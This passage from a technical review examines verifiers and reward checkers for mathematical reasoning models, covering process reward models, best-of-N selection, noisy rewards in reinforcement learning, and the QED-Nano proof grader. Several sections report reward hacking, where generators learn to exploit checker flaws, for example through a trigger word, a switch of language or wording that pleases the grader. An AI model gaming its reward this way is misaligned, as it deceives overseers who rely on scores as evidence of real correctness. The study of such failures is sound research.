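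A system can also use the verifier's scores to decide when not to answer. When Uesato and colleagues withheld answers on the 30% of GSM8K problems with the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The generator in that test was fine-tuned on worked solutions. The reduction was only about threefold for a generator trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, whose right answers more often had flawed reasoning.

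### Why best-of-N can hide a poor verifier

Best-of-N tests count the verifier's choice as correct if the final answer is correct. Suppose one solution reaches the correct answer through invalid steps and another is sound until an error in the last line. A verifier that checks the steps should give both a low score and may choose either, while one that only recognises plausible answers will choose the first and do better on the test.

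Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. Apart from the team's own two released verifiers, every open PRM in the test found the mistake in fewer than half of these solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B found it in 17% and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B in 12%. A Qwen model trained on Wang and colleagues' rollout labels found it in 4%, compared with 33% for one trained on human labels. Yet the two models' best-of-8 scores were within a point of each other.

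The contrast is even sharper between two 72-billion-parameter verifiers from the same team. The ORM chose a right answer for 68.9% of problems and the PRM for 69.3%, but their F1 scores on ProcessBench were 38.9 and 78.3. A developer who only needs right answers could use either. One who wants to show students the reasoning, or train a generator to reason soundly, would learn almost nothing about which to choose from the answer-selection scores.

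### PRMs that judge the answer

Some PRMs behave much like ORMs. Zhang and colleagues recorded which step each PRM scored lowest in solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator. Four of the open PRMs, including Skywork-PRM-7B and the original Math-Shepherd verifier, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the figure for a five-step solution would be 20%. The lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's overall score, whether the developer takes the minimum or the product of the step scores. Since the final step usually states the answer, these verifiers were in many cases judging the answer.

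The Qwen team attributes this pattern to developers tuning PRMs to do well on best-of-N. That may be part of the cause, but rollout labels can produce it without any such tuning. A completer can often correct a mistake in the middle of a solution but not a wrong answer already stated, so the last step gets the lowest label.

This also affects how a developer should combine the step scores. Multiplying them makes sense if they measure whether each step is correct. But a verifier trained on rollout labels estimates $V_i$, the chance of success after step $i$, and these estimates are successive forecasts of one event:

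$$V_i=\mathbb{E}\left[V_{i+1}\mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,i\right]$$

The score at the last step is the forecast made with the most information, and multiplying it by the earlier scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Suppose one solution takes a difficult route and scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, while another scores 0.6 at all three steps. The first is more likely to be right, with a 90% chance against 60%, but the product of its scores is lower, at 0.135 against 0.216.

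In practice, selecting answers by the last score doesn't always give the highest accuracy. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy for four verifiers trained on rollout labels. MMLU STEM, the only benchmark shown separately, consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Verifier | Seven benchmarks, last score | Seven benchmarks, product | MMLU STEM, last score | MMLU STEM, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd labels | 65.4% | 64.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
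| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 69.3% |

Without MMLU STEM, the last score would be better than the product for three of the four verifiers. Perhaps verifiers trained on numerical answers have difficulty scoring a final step that only names an option. But the product was at least slightly better for all four when they chose among solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator. The argument for the last score assumes that the verifier estimates $V$ perfectly. If its last estimate is noisy, the earlier ones can add information, so a developer should test both rules on the intended generator and problems.

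### Training on final answers or on a verifier's scores

An overrated solution costs one wrong answer in best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, it also makes the generator more likely to write similar solutions later.

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding a generator. In both, the generator wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team fine-tuned it on a selection of them, repeating this for up to five rounds. The first method selected solutions by their final answers, and the second selected the solution that an ORM scored highest. They tried both methods on a model prompted with only five worked examples and on one already fine-tuned on thousands. An ORM chose the final solutions in every case.

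| Starting model | Trained on | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Faulted by both annotators | Faulted by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Five examples | ORM scores | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuned | final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned | ORM scores | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

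For the model that started from five examples, training on ORM scores cut the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The ORM had learned only from final answers, so its scores added no new human judgement. Uesato and colleagues think that the ORM had learned to recognise sound steps, as its agreement with human step labels suggests, and that training on its scores led the generator to produce more of them.

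The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the whole improvement is in solutions that only one of the two annotators faulted. Both annotators faulted about four of 200 solutions after training on final answers and about five after training on ORM scores. Training on ORM scores may have made the generator's solutions clearer without reducing real mistakes. The two methods also differed in strictness. For this model, training on final answers used every solution with the right answer, while training on ORM scores used only the best one. The choice of reward made little difference to the reasoning of the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from people's worked solutions.

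### How often current checkers are wrong

Most current reinforcement learning for mathematics gets its reward from a program that compares final answers, sometimes with a model as a second checker. The figures below come from experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. These experiments usually count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is flawed.

Rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting right answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right ones. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected solutions, 38.5% were correct, and the program had usually failed to handle their language, formatting or notation. Acceptance also depends on the settings, with four configurations of common checkers accepting from 53.8% to 95.2%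 of a set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

Model-based checkers more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which in another test accepted only 2.0% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

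These rates can change as the generator improves. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong one's. That experiment didn't involve training, and Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have rarely measured the change during reinforcement learning.

### What the errors do to the trained model

Reinforcement learning often compares each solution's reward with its group's average, as in Fan and colleagues' training on verdicts. If two of eight solutions to a problem are right and the checker makes no mistakes, the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25.

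If the checker randomly rejects 10% of right solutions and accepts 30% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.9 for right solutions and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average advantages shrink to 0.45 and −0.15, 60% of their former size. This 60% is the factor $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$ from the theory of random label errors, and training should still move in the right direction as long as this factor is positive.

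Experiments partly support this. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where the factor is zero, it didn't learn. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, which the theory doesn't predict. The grouping of errors also matters, because flipping the rewards of just 10% of individual solutions lowered another model's score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

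False negatives mainly remove useful examples. In one experiment, training with a rule-based checker gave an average accuracy of 51.8%, and correcting its false negatives raised this to 54.5%. A generator can also adapt to patterns in what a checker rejects. When researchers made a checker reject all answers in English, the generator learned to answer in Chinese.

False positives tend to do more damage than false negatives. In one study of code generation, a model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With errors that shrank the advantages to 30% of their size, it scored 16.0 if most were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. One likely reason is that hard problems produce many groups in which every solution is wrong. With a perfect checker, such a group has no effect on training. If the checker accepts one solution in a group of eight wrong ones, that solution gets an advantage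 of 0.875. Random errors largely cancel because they push the model in different directions, but a checker that always accepts the same kind of wrong solution keeps pushing the model toward it.

In a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers altered a checker so that it accepted any solution containing a particular word, and the share of problems that the model trained with it truly solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage depended on how often the model already used the word and on how much more reward the word brought. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to rely on it, presumably because solving the problem earned more reward.

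Other systematic errors did less harm because the model couldn't reliably trigger them. In one case, software tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. Using the model's own wrong answers as references lowered accuracy steadily as their share grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a checker will affect training.

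PRMs can fail in this way too. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a PRM as its reward fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. In another, 43% of the gain in PRM reward disappeared when researchers reworded the solutions, so a large part of the gain came from the wording rather than the reasoning. Generators have also sometimes learned to pass model judges without solving the problem. One remedy for PRMs is to use final answers as the main reward and use the PRM only when every solution in a group is wrong.

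A more accurate checker doesn't always train a much better generator. One model-based checker was far better than a rule-based program at classifying answers but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model. Random rewards raised the score of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a set of MATH problems, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A gain by this model on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that the reward was useful. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the problems before. Given the first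 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

### QED-Nano: choosing a grader for proofs

A proof has no final answer that a program can check, so the reward has to come from a grader that reads the proof. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs for olympiad problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme worth up to 7 points for each problem, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B used that scheme to grade each proof during training.

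The team chose the grader by two tests. One used 438 solutions to 22 competition problems, graded by people. The other used solutions to 60 of the team's own training problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference. For each problem $i$ and solution $j$, they subtracted the problem's average grade from the solution's grade $r_{ij}$. The grader's error was the average distance between its results and those from the reference grades $r^*_{ij}$:

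$$\text{error}=\text{average of }\left|\,(r_{ij}-\bar r_i)-(r^*_{ij}-\bar r^*_i)\,\right|$$

A grader that gives every solution one point too many counts as having zero error. This suits the training method, which subtracts the group's average score and so cancels the extra point.

The wording of the instructions affected the grader's error more than the size of the model did. On the human-graded solutions, GPT-OSS-20B's error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points across five sets of instructions, and the strictest set gave the lowest error. On the training problems, its error was 1.19, compared with 1.16 for a model with 120 billion parameters. Showing the grader a reference proof made its grading slightly worse. The team chose the smaller model because it was faster and cheaper.

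An error of 1.2 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the grades vary. If four proofs deserve 7, 3, 1 and 1 points, a grader that gives them all the same mark has an error of 2. If they deserve 1, 1, 0 and 0, its error is only 0.5. The paper gives no such baseline. The measure also treats overrating and underrating alike, although the experiments above suggest that overrating does more harm in training.

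Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on ProofBench, a set of proof problems, from 33.3% to 44.9%. On a second set, IMO-ProofBench, the score hardly changed, from 39.5% to 40.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had written the marking schemes and helped to choose the training grader, also graded both tests. Accuracy on olympiad problems with checkable answers, a more independent sign of progress, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, although the team hadn't trained the model on such problems.

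To check whether the model had learned to exploit its grader, an experienced evaluator from the team also read proofs for 14 problems and compared their own grades with Gemini's. Qu and colleagues report no clear evidence of exploitation. They found that the grades agreed on most problems, though Gemini was occasionally a little too generous. In the worst case, it gave full marks to a long algebraic proof that the evaluator found wrong and gave 0. The evaluator found another long calculation too complex to check and accepted Gemini's verdict on it. Some of the generosity came from the marking schemes, which gave a point for a step that the evaluator considered trivial, so a better grader following the same schemes would still be too generous there.

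This check covered Gemini, which graded the tests, but not GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the reward. The comparison would not have shown whether the model had learned to earn reward from GPT-OSS-20B in ways that didn't raise its grades from Gemini.

### What a report on one system can't show

A report on one model trained with one grader can show that the model improved, but not how much the grader's errors limited the improvement. That would require comparing it with a second model trained on the same problems with more accurate grades. If the training grader and the test grader make the same mistakes, part of a higher test score may come from wrong solutions that both accept.

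Tests of the grader before training don't settle this either. Qu and colleagues tested their grader on proofs from models that had not yet been trained with it, and later proofs may contain mistakes that the earlier ones didn't. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the generator's own solutions at both the start and the end of training. For a proof-writing model, people would have to grade a sample from each stage without knowing which stage a proof came from. If the training grader's scores had risen much more than the human scores, the model would have learned to exploit the grader's errors as well as to write better proofs.
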